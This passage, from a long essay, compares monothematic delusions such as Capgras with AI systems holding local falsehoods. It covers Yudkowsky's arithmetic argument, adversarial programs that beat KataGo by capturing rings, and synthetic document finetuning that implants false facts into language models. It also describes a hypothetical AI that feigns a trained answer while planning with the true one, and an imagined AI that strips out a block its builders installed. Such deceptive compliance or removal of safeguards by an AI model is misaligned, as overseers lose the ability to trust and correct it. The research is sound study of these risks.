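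Fear and Healy report that patients with delusional disorder scored the same as healthy people on schizotypy, a tendency to have odd beliefs and experiences. This supports Munro's description, because a general failure to reject odd ideas should raise the score. But the patients did have many dysfunctional attitudes. Fear and Healy also mention some evidence of disturbed reasoning in both delusional disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder. If so, disturbed reasoning alone can't explain why people become deluded.

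Most of the evidence on monothematic delusions after brain damage comes from single patients, and it is mixed. Feinberg and colleagues found clear deficits in their patient with Fregoli delusion, but the deluded stroke patients in the 2020 study did not do significantly worse than the others on a short test of frontal lobe functions. Nie quotes Davies and Egan's description of monothematic delusions as islands "in a sea of apparent normality". The word "apparent" matters because a patient can seem normal to his family and doctor and still do badly on a test that requires him to give up a mistaken idea.

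### Judging other people's delusions

Patients often recognise delusions in others. Nie cites a 1997 study by Startup in which people with schizophrenia had little difficulty identifying other people's delusions as symptoms of illness but did not apply the same standards to their own. Andrew Young asked people with Capgras delusion what they would think if he said that an impostor had replaced his wife. They often answered that it would be unbelievable, or a sign that he had gone mad. FE, who thought his reflection was another man, listened carefully to his family's arguments and often agreed with their logic, but kept his delusion.

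These patients have clearly not lost their standards for judging beliefs. But the comparison is not quite fair, because Young's question offered only his own word as evidence for an impostor. Even someone with a badly weakened ability to evaluate beliefs might reject a claim with so little support. A better test would describe a stranger whose body no longer responds to his wife's face, and ask the patient what that man should conclude. If the patient said the man was ill, he would have judged the same evidence differently in his own case. If he said the man's wife was an impostor, his judgement would be poor in both cases.

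### Four explanations and what they predict

Theorists have proposed several explanations for why a patient has only one delusion. Each implies that something else should also go wrong in certain circumstances.

| Explanation | What else the patient should get wrong |
|---|---|
| The damage is general, but few bizarre ideas occur to him | Any bizarre idea that an odd event suggests |
| The ability is only weakened, but one false signal keeps returning | Anything that another lasting false signal suggests |
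| The fault affects only one domain, such as identifying people | Other judgements in that domain |
| A motive protects the belief | Other facts that are equally hard to bear |

### Few bizarre ideas to accept

Most of what we see and hear is true, so someone who accepted everything would usually be right. A patient with severe general damage might therefore seem normal until something strange happened to him.

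Optical illusions are a simple test of this explanation. Davies and Egan suggest that people automatically believe what they perceive and need executive functions and working memory to reconsider those beliefs. Nie objects that, on this account, a patient who had lost these abilities would believe every illusion he saw. Martin Davies and Max Coltheart had written in 2000 that they very much doubted patients would do this.

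Researchers could easily test this by showing patients two equal lines that look unequal, letting them measure the lines, and then asking which is longer.

DS readily accepted his father's story about sending the impostor to China, but this is weak evidence that he would believe anything, because the story was plausible given his existing belief in the impostor. The results on liberal acceptance are better evidence for a general fault, although they come mainly from people with schizophrenia, and Samson and colleagues rate them as poor.

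The main difficulty is that bizarre ideas are common. Over several years, anyone will have vivid dreams, mishear remarks and come across absurd rumours. A patient who could not reject such ideas should come to believe some of them, and his family would probably notice.

### A weakened ability and a signal that returns

Coltheart and colleagues avoid this difficulty by supposing that the patient's weakened ability still lets him reject an odd idea that occurs once, but not one that returns every time he sees his wife.

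A mild general weakness in judging ideas could lead to a single delusion if one idea keeps recurring. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patient wrongly accepts a bizarre idea on one occasion in a hundred. If ten different ideas each occur to him once during a year, he has about a 10 per cent chance of accepting at least one of them. If the same idea occurs to him every day, he has a 97 per cent chance of accepting it at least once. These figures exaggerate the effect because they assume that each day's judgement is independent, whereas someone who rejected an idea yesterday has reasons to reject it today.

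Some patients do seem to reason their way out of a delusion repeatedly, only to be convinced again by their own experience. Nie recounts Maher's description of a man with schizophrenia who heard well-known people talking to him in his room. The man often reasoned that the voices were his own thoughts, but within minutes he was answering them again. Similarly, DS relapsed a week after he had accepted his father.

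Nie replies that Maher could give the same explanation without assuming that belief evaluation is damaged. In the example above, if a bizarre idea came to a healthy person every day and they had a one in a thousand chance of accepting it each time, they would have a 31 per cent chance of accepting it within a year. To choose between the theories, we would need to measure both how strong the signal is and how weak the patient's judgement is, and it is unclear how to do either. In 2001, two-factor theorists themselves complained that Maher could not say how strange an experience must be to cause a delusion.

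The objection is good, but the two theories are not quite equally well supported. The four patients with ventromedial damage also lacked the response to familiar faces, presumably every day, yet they had no delusion. Repeatedly lacking the response was not enough to cause a delusion, unless Corlett is right that their impairment differed from that of Capgras patients.

Researchers could also look for patients with a second lasting false signal. If a man with Capgras delusion about his wife has a stroke that paralyses his left arm, he should be more likely than other stroke patients to deny the paralysis or disown the arm. The delusion should also weaken if his wife goes away for several months, because the signal would stop, and if it stayed just as strong it would need another explanation.

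### A fault in one domain

In *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification*, Wilkinson says that a general reasoning bias seems inconsistent with how normal many patients are outside the delusion. His account suggests a narrower fault. Judging that a woman looks like one's wife means attributing a property to her, while judging that she is one's wife means linking her to someone one already knows. If the mind makes these judgements in different ways, a patient could lose the ability to identify people and still reason well about what they are like.

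Such a patient should make other mistakes about who people are. DS did when he thought photographs of one model showed three different women. But the man who doubted his son never doubted his daughter, so his delusion covered only some people. The delusion in the 1979 case extended beyond people, since the man also believed in a second house.

Wilkinson considers whether such differences arise because patients with a greater loss of emotional response misidentify more people, beginning with those they know best. Researchers could check this by measuring patients' emotional responses to relatives, friends and acquaintances. The idea would not easily explain the man with the son and daughter, since he presumably knew both equally well.

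A fault in one domain explains a delusion's narrow theme better than general damage does. But then each kind of delusion needs its own fault, and it would be a coincidence that people who think they are dead and people who think their wives are impostors resist argument in much the same way.

### A motive for keeping one belief

In 2009 McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that our system for evaluating beliefs may have parts that work like shear pins, the weak parts in some machines that break when the load is too great and so protect the rest of the machine. In the mind, these parts normally limit how much our desires influence our beliefs. Under extreme stress they break, and the person can believe something comforting that he would otherwise reject.

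If a delusion protects a person from a fact he can't bear, that would explain why only one belief goes wrong, since he may have only one such fact. The delusion should then begin in a crisis and comfort him, and he should be worse off without it.

*Delusions in the Two-Factor Theory* (Lancellotta and Bortolotti, 2020) describes a man who had recently become disabled and whose partner had left him for someone else. He came to believe that she still loved him and had married him. The delusion may have protected him from depression or even suicide, and he gradually gave it up. The paper also describes Barbara, whose unfaithful husband had left her and who had thought of suicide. She came to believe that God spoke to her and told her she was never wrong.

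Denial of paralysis is another delusion that could plausibly be motivated. Patients who deny their paralysis may admit to other ailments, as we would expect if only the paralysis were too distressing to accept. However, faulty monitoring of movement would explain the same pattern without any motive.

Capgras delusion fits much less well. Lancellotta and Bortolotti see little reason to think it arises in response to a crisis or relieves one. They suggest it might spare the patient the thought that he is mentally ill. But any delusion he took to be true could do that, so the benefit does not explain why he believes in an impostor in particular. Many patients also know how mad their claim sounds, which makes it less likely that the delusion spares them that thought.

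The shear-pin idea also conflicts with Coltheart's theory. As Lancellotta and Bortolotti point out, a shear pin breaks by design, whereas Coltheart thinks the ability to evaluate beliefs is damaged. The idea is compatible with McKay's own model, in which the second factor is a bias. McKay and Dennett thought desires influence delusions too strongly for delusions to have evolved because they are useful, but left open whether some delusions help the person psychologically.

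Lancellotta and Bortolotti propose comparing people who have delusions with people who have none but face the same crisis or have the same strange experiences. If the delusion helps, those without it should be worse off. Such a study would have to allow for brain damage that dulls the emotions, since researchers could mistake the resulting calm for a benefit of the delusion.

### Which theories meet Nie's challenge

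Maher's theory meets the specificity challenge because, on this theory, the patient reasons normally about one abnormal experience, which concerns one kind of thing. It has more trouble with the evidence challenge. Theories that rely on a general bias handle that challenge better but have trouble with specificity. Nie thinks the two-factor theory improves on both but keeps some of their faults, and concludes that all of them are missing something.

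He suggests that the cause is an experience in which something seems so clearly true that it compels belief. The person also has evidence against it, and believes whichever has the greater force. A patient could then fully understand the evidence, as FE apparently did, and still be unable to accept its conclusion. The delusion would be narrow because only one thing seems true in this way.

This would meet both challenges, but we need a way to recognise such an experience without relying on the delusion it is supposed to cause. Two equal lines can also look clearly unequal, but we don't believe they are once we have measured them. Nie uses this illusion to argue that experience does not always outweigh reason, so he has to explain what the Capgras patient's experience has that the illusion lacks.

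The most promising explanation for Capgras delusion combines a weakened ability to give up mistaken ideas with a faulty signal that keeps returning. This explanation can meet both challenges, and part of the signal has been measured. It also implies that patients should be slightly but consistently worse than other people at giving up mistaken ideas about neutral subjects. For primary erotomania, where nobody has found a faulty signal, a motive may explain more. Believing that someone important secretly loves you is comforting, especially after a divorce.

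## Whether greater capability removes a local falsehood

If Capgras delusion lasts because the patient has partly lost the ability to reject mistaken ideas, a mind better at rejecting them should find such a belief harder to keep, and a capable enough mind might be unable to keep one at all. Researchers who study how to control advanced AI have debated this, partly because some of their proposals depend on a very capable system staying ignorant or mistaken about one thing.

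### The argument from arithmetic

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, argued that capability removes local falsehoods in a September 2021 online chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He imagined training a young AI to expect that 2 + 2 = 5 in a few special contexts, then scaling it up without retraining it. He thought a superhuman version would very probably realise that 2 + 2 = 4 follows from the Peano axioms, the basic rules from which mathematicians derive arithmetic. He expected the general methods behind the AI's skill to generalise better than the "2 + 2 = 5" patch.

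Yudkowsky meant this as an analogy. Developers might train a weak AI not to manipulate people by penalising any manipulation they could detect. He predicted that a much more capable version would manipulate people in ways the developers could not detect, because its general ability to plan would outgrow that training. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* makes a similar point about training an AI to accept human correction, using the false sum 222 + 222 = 555. An AI might learn to give that answer in training, but he thought it would very probably stop doing so on new and very different mathematical problems.

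The essay also distinguishes beliefs from goals. When a belief is wrong, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", and training can correct the error, but nothing corrects an unwanted goal in the same way. The arithmetic example is therefore more convincing as a claim about false beliefs than as an analogy for goals.

An anonymous chat participant replied that the outcome would depend on how deep the patch went. Superficial patches might fail, but a useful AI would need deep ones. This reply is reasonable for goals but harder to apply to arithmetic, because an AI deeply committed to 222 + 222 = 555 would be bad at arithmetic in general.

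Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument describe three difficulties for anyone who wants a capable AI to believe the false sum.

First, evidence will contradict the falsehood. A useful AI needs some general process that detects surprises and corrects whatever led to them. An AI with a false belief about 222 + 222 will sooner or later count two crates of 222 apples and get 444. To preserve the belief, its builders would have to protect it from the correcting process. They would also have to protect that safeguard, since the process could identify it as a source of mistakes.

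The second is consistency. An AI that can discover general principles must compare its beliefs with one another. It will notice that 2 + 2 = 4, that 111 + 111 = 222, and that four 111s make 444. These beliefs conflict with 222 + 222 = 555, so an AI that tries to resolve conflicts will keep re-examining the false sum.

The third is that the builders may not get what they wanted. The AI might conclude that people want a memorised answer to this one question. It would then say 555 when asked, but use 444 in its plans.

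This last possibility is the hardest to rule out, because the AI would pass any test that only asked it for the sum. It would resemble patients with double bookkeeping, who say one thing and act as if another were true. Researchers who train false facts into language models face the same problem, so they have to test more than direct answers.

### What follows from one false sum

Ordinary arithmetic shows how far the damage would spread if an AI really used the false sum in its reasoning:

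1. The AI believes that 222 + 222 = 555.
2. It can also work out that 222 + 222 = 444.
3. So 444 = 555.
4. Subtracting 444 from both sides gives 0 = 111.
5. Dividing both sides by 111 gives 0 = 1.
6. Multiplying both sides by any number n gives 0 = n.

Every number now equals zero, so all numbers equal one another and every equation is true.

The AI could avoid the last two steps if it accepted that 111 and 0 were the same number and gave up dividing by 111. Its numbers would then work like hours on a 111-hour clock, where 100 + 20 = 9. This arithmetic is consistent, and mathematicians use others like it, but an AI that relied on it could not tell 111 apples from none.

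A simpler solution is never to reason from the false sum. The AI would say 555 when asked for the sum and otherwise ignore that answer. It could then do arithmetic correctly, but there would be little reason to say it believed the sum.

The belief "this woman is an impostor" is different, because no theorem contradicts it. A look-alike could have stolen the wife's ring and learned the family's history, and the man would then see and hear exactly what he does now. This is very improbable but not contradictory, so an AI or a person could be perfect at logic and still believe it. Rejecting the idea requires judging how probable it is, which two-factor theorists think these patients do badly. Greater capability would help only if it included better judgement of that kind.

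### How much a falsehood touches

The two examples suggest that whether greater capability removes a falsehood depends on how many other beliefs, predictions and actions it is connected to. Here are four cases, including one from the board game Go.

| False belief | What it conflicts with | How often events test it |
|---|---|---|
| 222 + 222 = 555 | All of arithmetic | Often, in a system that calculates |
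| My wife is an impostor | Her ring, her memories and what everyone says | Every day |
| A minor medieval battle took place a year later than it did | A few other dates | Almost never |
| A certain ring of stones in Go is safe | The rules of capture | Rarely in normal games |

A falsehood can conflict with many other beliefs even if events rarely test it, and events can often test a falsehood that conflicts with few. Conflicts with many beliefs give a mind many ways to discover the error, but only if it compares those beliefs. When events often test a falsehood, the mind can learn from its failures without comparing beliefs. We should therefore expect greater capability to remove the false sum quickly, but perhaps never to remove the mistake about the battle.

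A lack of testing alone cannot explain why Capgras delusion persists. The patient's belief bears on many other things and meets contrary evidence daily, yet it can last for years. Something else must sustain it, such as a false signal or a fault in evaluating beliefs.

### An AI that does not know about your basement

Some researchers have considered giving an AI a deliberate gap in its knowledge, called an "epistemic exclusion", instead of a false belief. The AI would not model some part of physical or mathematical reality, or would model it only in a restricted way. For example, its builders might not want it to model human minds in detail, in case it used the model to manipulate people. According to *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, Yudkowsky suggested an exclusion to stop an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences,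 which might otherwise exploit it.

A gap creates no contradictions, so it avoids the collapse of arithmetic. But most facts are connected to many others. Suppose an AI must predict everything in the world except what is in your basement. To predict your electricity bill or what you will carry upstairs tomorrow, it needs information about the basement, so it might build something that works as a model of the basement even though it isn't officially one.

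The same thing happens in mathematics. Suppose a brilliant mathematician must never know whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add to 9, and any number whose digits add to a multiple of 9 is divisible by 9, so the mathematician would have to ignore that rule whenever 333 came up. Multiplying 3 by (100 + 10 + 1) would also show that 333 is not prime. Each new method the mathematician learned could require another exception.

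*For Limited Superintelligences* raises the further problem that a capable AI might notice the gap and remove it. In its example, an AI finds a strange block in its own thinking, suspects that a hostile intelligence put it there, and removes it as a precaution, even though the AI's own builders had installed it. This is a single imagined case, and the essay acknowledges obvious objections to generalising from it. A more ordinary reason to remove the block would be that it made the AI's predictions worse.

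In practice, an exclusion may not need to be perfect. Builders who don't want an AI to model people in great detail are trying to prevent a particular danger, so the AI needs only enough ignorance to prevent it, even if it still knows something about people or predicts other things less well than it could. Similarly, a false belief only has to survive the inferences a mind actually makes, which are far fewer than those it could make.

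### Errors that rarely cost anything

The main reason to doubt that greater capability removes every local falsehood is that training improves a system mostly where its errors lead to failures. Correcting an error that matters in one game out of a million hardly changes the system's results, so training does little to correct it. Checking beliefs also takes time and computing power. No mind can check all its beliefs against one another, so even a very capable one has to choose which to examine.

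A system can be far better than any person on average and still make gross mistakes in rare situations. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, which beats people or other strong opponents, from perfect play, which chooses a best move in every legal position. It studies the difference in Connect Four and a simpler game, Chomp, because a computer can check whether each move in these games is correct. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and many later programs use the same method.

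The Go program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Yet it often mishandled ladders, a common pattern that beginners learn (*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, 2025).

### Circular groups in Go

The best-documented defect of this kind also comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

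Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning. It also searches ahead, and researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of possible continuations it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues trained an opposing program, which they called an adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo.

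The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked almost every time when KataGo did not search ahead. They then blocked the trick with a simple rule and trained a second adversary, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it.

The second adversary won all 1,048 games against a KataGo that did not search. More search helped only a little:

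| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82 per cent |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72 per cent |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

Human amateurs could beat the adversary, but it beat KataGo because KataGo misevaluated one kind of position. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often fell only one move before KataGo lost the ring. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Other people have used the same method against several other leading Go programs.

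KataGo's estimate is confidently wrong about one narrow subject, although the program is otherwise superhuman. The estimate is not a belief in the full human sense, but it guides the program's moves.

The error probably comes from a shortcut. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suggests that the network may pass information about eyes from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring, that information could travel round and return to its starting point, so the network would count the same eye more than once. Groups with two or more eyes are almost always safe in the program's training games, so the network would judge this group safe too.

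Training by self-play could then leave the error in place. Large rings are rare in normal games, and when one does appear, the opponent is a copy of the same program and misjudges it too, so neither side finds the capture. The program therefore seldom gets the corrective feedback that Yudkowsky describes as reality "hitting back".

### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with circular groups. Later versions reliably beat the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further, it won 47 per cent of its games against a May 2023 version at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a circular group.

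Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and tried two of their own. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the adversary. In the second, they replaced the convolutional network KataGo then used with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A convolutional network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might be why KataGo learned a rule that failed for large groups.

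They then trained a new adversary against each repaired program. All the results below are for 65,536 visits per move.

| Repair | Games lost to the new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on circular positions (May 2024 version) | 56 per cent |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42 per cent |
| Vision transformer | 78 per cent |

All three adversaries still won by capturing rings. The rings differed in size and in the stones inside them, but a person would find them all about equally easy to handle. The transformer's result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play instead.

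The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, another new adversary won 81 per cent of its games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers cut the original adversary's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent. But that adversary had no chance to adapt to the new network, and adversaries that did adapt defeated the other repairs.

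Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness. In one type of position, KataGo gave away two stones because it predicted that it would capture a stone in return, but a rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal. KataGo's network receives information about which moves this rule forbids, but the rule rarely affects who wins, so training gave the network little incentive to learn when it matters.

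These results support Yudkowsky's expectation that patches generalise badly. The two repairs that trained KataGo against particular attacks largely stopped those attacks but failed against slightly different ones. The results also count against another part of his argument. His example assumes that the AI has already learned correct arithmetic and that only the patch is false, whereas in Go the patch was true and the general method was wrong. If a system's general method contains a shortcut that fails in rare cases, making the system stronger in ordinary cases need not correct the shortcut.

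Yudkowsky could reply that KataGo is too narrow to test his claim. It cannot read the rules of Go, notice that it keeps losing rings and work out why. A more general system could do this, and might then correct the error everywhere at once. That is plausible, but it would first have to notice the problem. People had used KataGo to play and to study their games since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before they trained a program to look for it.

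### Go programs in 2026

It is unclear whether the latest version of KataGo still misjudges circular groups. In 2025, its developers were still training it to correct particular blind spots, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page. In August 2026 they began moving its main training run to transformer networks, which they describe as stronger and more efficient. Their announcements of the change do not mention circular groups, and because the earlier transformer failed, the new ones may still have the problem.

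People can now sometimes beat KataGo without any such trick, but only with a handicap. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, became the first person to win a series against it, as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports. He received a two-stone handicap, according to the Korean journalist 천 (2026) in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, and needed 290 moves to win the second game by four and a half points. By contrast, the researcher who had learned to capture rings once beat a KataGo program after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

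## False facts trained into language models

KataGo's mistake about rings of stones arose by accident, and people found it only by training a program to look for weaknesses. With language models, researchers can choose a false fact, train it into a model, and compare the model before and after. Doctors can rarely examine a patient with Capgras delusion before the delusion begins, so these experiments can show more directly how one false belief affects the rest of a system's thinking.

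A language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it answers questions as an assistant. They can also give it a system prompt, which is instructions that come before the conversation.

### What it means to say that a model believes something

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses Daniel Dennett's definition of belief, under which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. This is close to Schwitzgebel's view that a belief is a set of dispositions. Some philosophers also require the system to represent the fact internally, but Dennett's definition does not.

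The definition is harder to apply to a language model than to a dog. We know roughly what dogs want, so if one runs to the kitchen, we can infer that it expects food there. Nobody is sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so many combinations of beliefs and aims could explain the same answer. People who lie can also reveal what they really believe through their actions, but a model that only converses takes no actions other than writing.

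A model may also be playing a role. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt from an honesty test that cast it as a Secret Service agent hiding a security breach from the President. It lied to the President, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. It almost always dropped characters of this kind when told that it could stop role-playing. When a system prompt said that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, Gemini was very hard to talk out of the claim. It gave up the claim more readily if the prompt had told it to pretend. Smith and colleagues suspect that a plausible prompt can change what a model believes, whereas the model treats an implausible one as a role to play.

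Currie thought that deluded patients only imagine what they claim to believe. Similarly, a model that states a false fact might believe it or might only be playing along. Training the fact into the model does not settle which. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers still have to test for the belief in the same ways as before.

### Editing one fact at a time

Early editing methods treated a fact as a link stored at some place in the network. To make a model say that Rome is the capital of France, researchers would find where the network linked France to Paris and overwrite that link.

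Changing one fact implies changes to others. If Rome were the capital of France, the French parliament would presumably meet there. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that prominent editing methods often failed to make these further changes, so a model could state the new fact and still reason from the old one. Edits can also disturb knowledge that should stay the same. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) traces this to correlations inside the network, which may connect facts that people would consider unrelated.

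*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) lists twelve open problems for the approach, including whether language models have beliefs to edit. It can also be unclear what a successful edit would change. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. It is not obvious whether the model should conclude that the year has a different length or that something else keeps it the same.

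### How synthetic document finetuning works

Slocum and colleagues avoid that uncertainty by describing a whole world in which the false fact is true. They adapted a method that researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had published earlier in 2025. It works as follows:

1. The researchers prepare several paragraphs about a world where the fact holds, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
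2. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, and thinks up particular documents of each kind.
3. It writes the documents, criticises them and revises them. The researchers used 40,000 for each fact, averaging about 500 tokens (words or parts of words).
4. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
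5. They train an assistant model to predict the text of all these documents, apart from the tag.

The tag and the web pages keep the model from mentioning its new fact all the time. The model learns to associate the subject with the tag, which never appears in normal use.

The variety of the documents mattered. Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description. These models did about as well on direct questions but much worse at using the fact in other contexts. The apparent credibility of the sources made little difference. Models learned as much from documents that cited nobody as from those that cited famous institutions.

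### Which facts behaved like knowledge

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, ranging from plausible to egregious, one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They compared synthetic document finetuning with a system prompt (the most convincing of 20 that another model had written) and with AlphaEdit, a recent method for overwriting stored links.

| Kind of false fact | Example | After synthetic document finetuning |
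|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Behaved like genuine knowledge on all three kinds of test |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly behaved like genuine knowledge |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Guided answers and survived most challenges, but looked different inside the network |
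| Egregious error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Guided fewer answers, often gave way to scrutiny, and looked different inside the network |

The results for the most recent events are less impressive than they look. The researchers chose surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and trained the model to believe that they had not happened. The model's original training data did not cover these events, so its answers often fitted the false version even before this additional training.

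Among the 24 facts, the best predictor of success was the probability that the model, before training on the documents, assigned to the false answer in a multiple-choice question (r² near 0.6 on most measures). This would fit Bayes' rule if the documents acted as evidence and the model's earlier training supplied the prior.

### Using the fact in distant inferences

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model used a fact as well as repeating it by setting tasks where the fact mattered only indirectly. One false fact was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and roughly estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The temperature affects the budget only because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model then judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or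 the true one.

Synthetic document finetuning and prompting both passed these tests for most facts, while AlphaEdit largely failed. According to another false fact, traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence, and brain scans explain why. When a university committee asked whether finance students should take neuroscience courses, the finetuned model recommended them and cited the invented brain scans. The model edited with AlphaEdit set out the case for each side and never mentioned the scans. The finetuning documents were all in English, but the finetuned models' answers fitted the false facts just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

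These beliefs therefore spread as true beliefs would have. Other researchers have found this harder to achieve. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a May 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that models often recalled a fact when asked but ignored it in later tasks. For example, a model might learn that European regulators prefer a cautious style of programming, but fail to consider this when asked to rewrite a program. Training on documents about that kind of program helped. Like Cherniak's man with the match and the petrol tank, the model has the belief but nothing in the situation prompts the model to recall it.

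Apollo's training recipe differed from the original, and its tasks contained fewer cues to the fact. A question about bakeries is an obvious cue for baking temperatures, even if their link to the budget is indirect.

### Survival under challenge

Prompting did much worse when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. They told each model that someone had just trained it on something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, but most facts from synthetic document finetuning survived, and some models tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the invented world.

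Models relied on the egregious facts in some contexts but rejected them in others. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong. Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street were divided in much the same way. The model's answers are better evidence for compartmentalized beliefs than most of the clinical cases, because the researchers could test the same system both ways and knew exactly what text it had been trained on.

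Longer reasoning did little to make a model reject false facts it had been trained on. Researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and told it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. It kept the false facts about equally often whether it reasoned briefly or for as many as 1,200 tokens. Once it had started to reason from either the true or the false version of a fact, it switched to the other in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. In one answer, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice for baking cakes but still concluded that 450°F was best.

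In that answer, Qwen resembles the man in the 1979 case, who also recognised reasons to doubt his belief. But Qwen may simply have had no practice at questioning its beliefs. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training rewards models for solving problems and gives them little reason to examine what they already believe.

### What the network's activity shows

A model could behave as if a fact were true while still representing it internally as false. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a network's internal activity whether it is processing a true or false statement. They trained the probes on general knowledge and then applied them to the implanted facts. Except when the implanted fact was egregious, the probes usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

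Passing this test is not enough to show that a model holds a belief firmly, because the prompted models also passed it and then stopped asserting the false facts when challenged.

In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any single pattern of activity could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model, and also included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a new kind of probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. The probe detected most of the false facts, but it failed on all the events after the end of the training data and on three of the five earlier events. The network's activity for those falsehoods therefore looked like its activity for genuine knowledge.

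However, the probe's ability to detect the false facts does not prove that the model disbelieved them. The probe relied partly on a pattern that also appears when a model reads about hypothetical situations, which might mean that the model treated the facts as suppositions. But it also relied on how ordinary a text seemed, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise unusually often, so the probe may have learned to recognise the documents' style.

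### Documents labelled false, and training to pretend

Slocum and colleagues added a line to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In a second version, they also listed the false statements in each document. In a third, they described each document as a fake from "Makebelievistan". The warnings weakened belief in the egregious false facts but had little or no effect on belief in the others. If the model had weighed the documents as evidence, a warning that they were false should have led it to give them almost no weight.

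The models could understand the warnings. When asked whether such a document was trustworthy, they easily recognised that it was not. During training, they either failed to use this ability or learned the false content anyway.

The researchers got a very different result when they trained the model on example conversations whose system prompts said that certain facts were false and that the assistant must pretend they were true. The model no longer showed the belief once they removed the system prompt. Example conversations without the pretence could implant facts about as well as documents did, so the conversation format alone does not explain the failure. An instruction to pretend at the top of ordinary documents weakened the belief but did not always prevent it.

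Slocum and colleagues think that, in the conversations, the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it normally answers. If so, pretending and believing are separable in a language model, as Currie's theory of delusions requires them to be in people. Currie also thinks patients may move from pretending to believing, but the models did not.

### False facts in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new round of training for every fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed between special markers in its system prompt. They generated about ten thousand false facts and trained models, mainly Qwen3-8B, on documents that were each preceded by the relevant fact. They then tested the models with facts they had never seen, and counted an answer as belief only if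 it relied on the fact and did not mention its source.

The original model met this standard 9 per cent of the time on simple questions. After training on 100 facts, the rate was 65 per cent, and after 10,000 it was 86 per cent.

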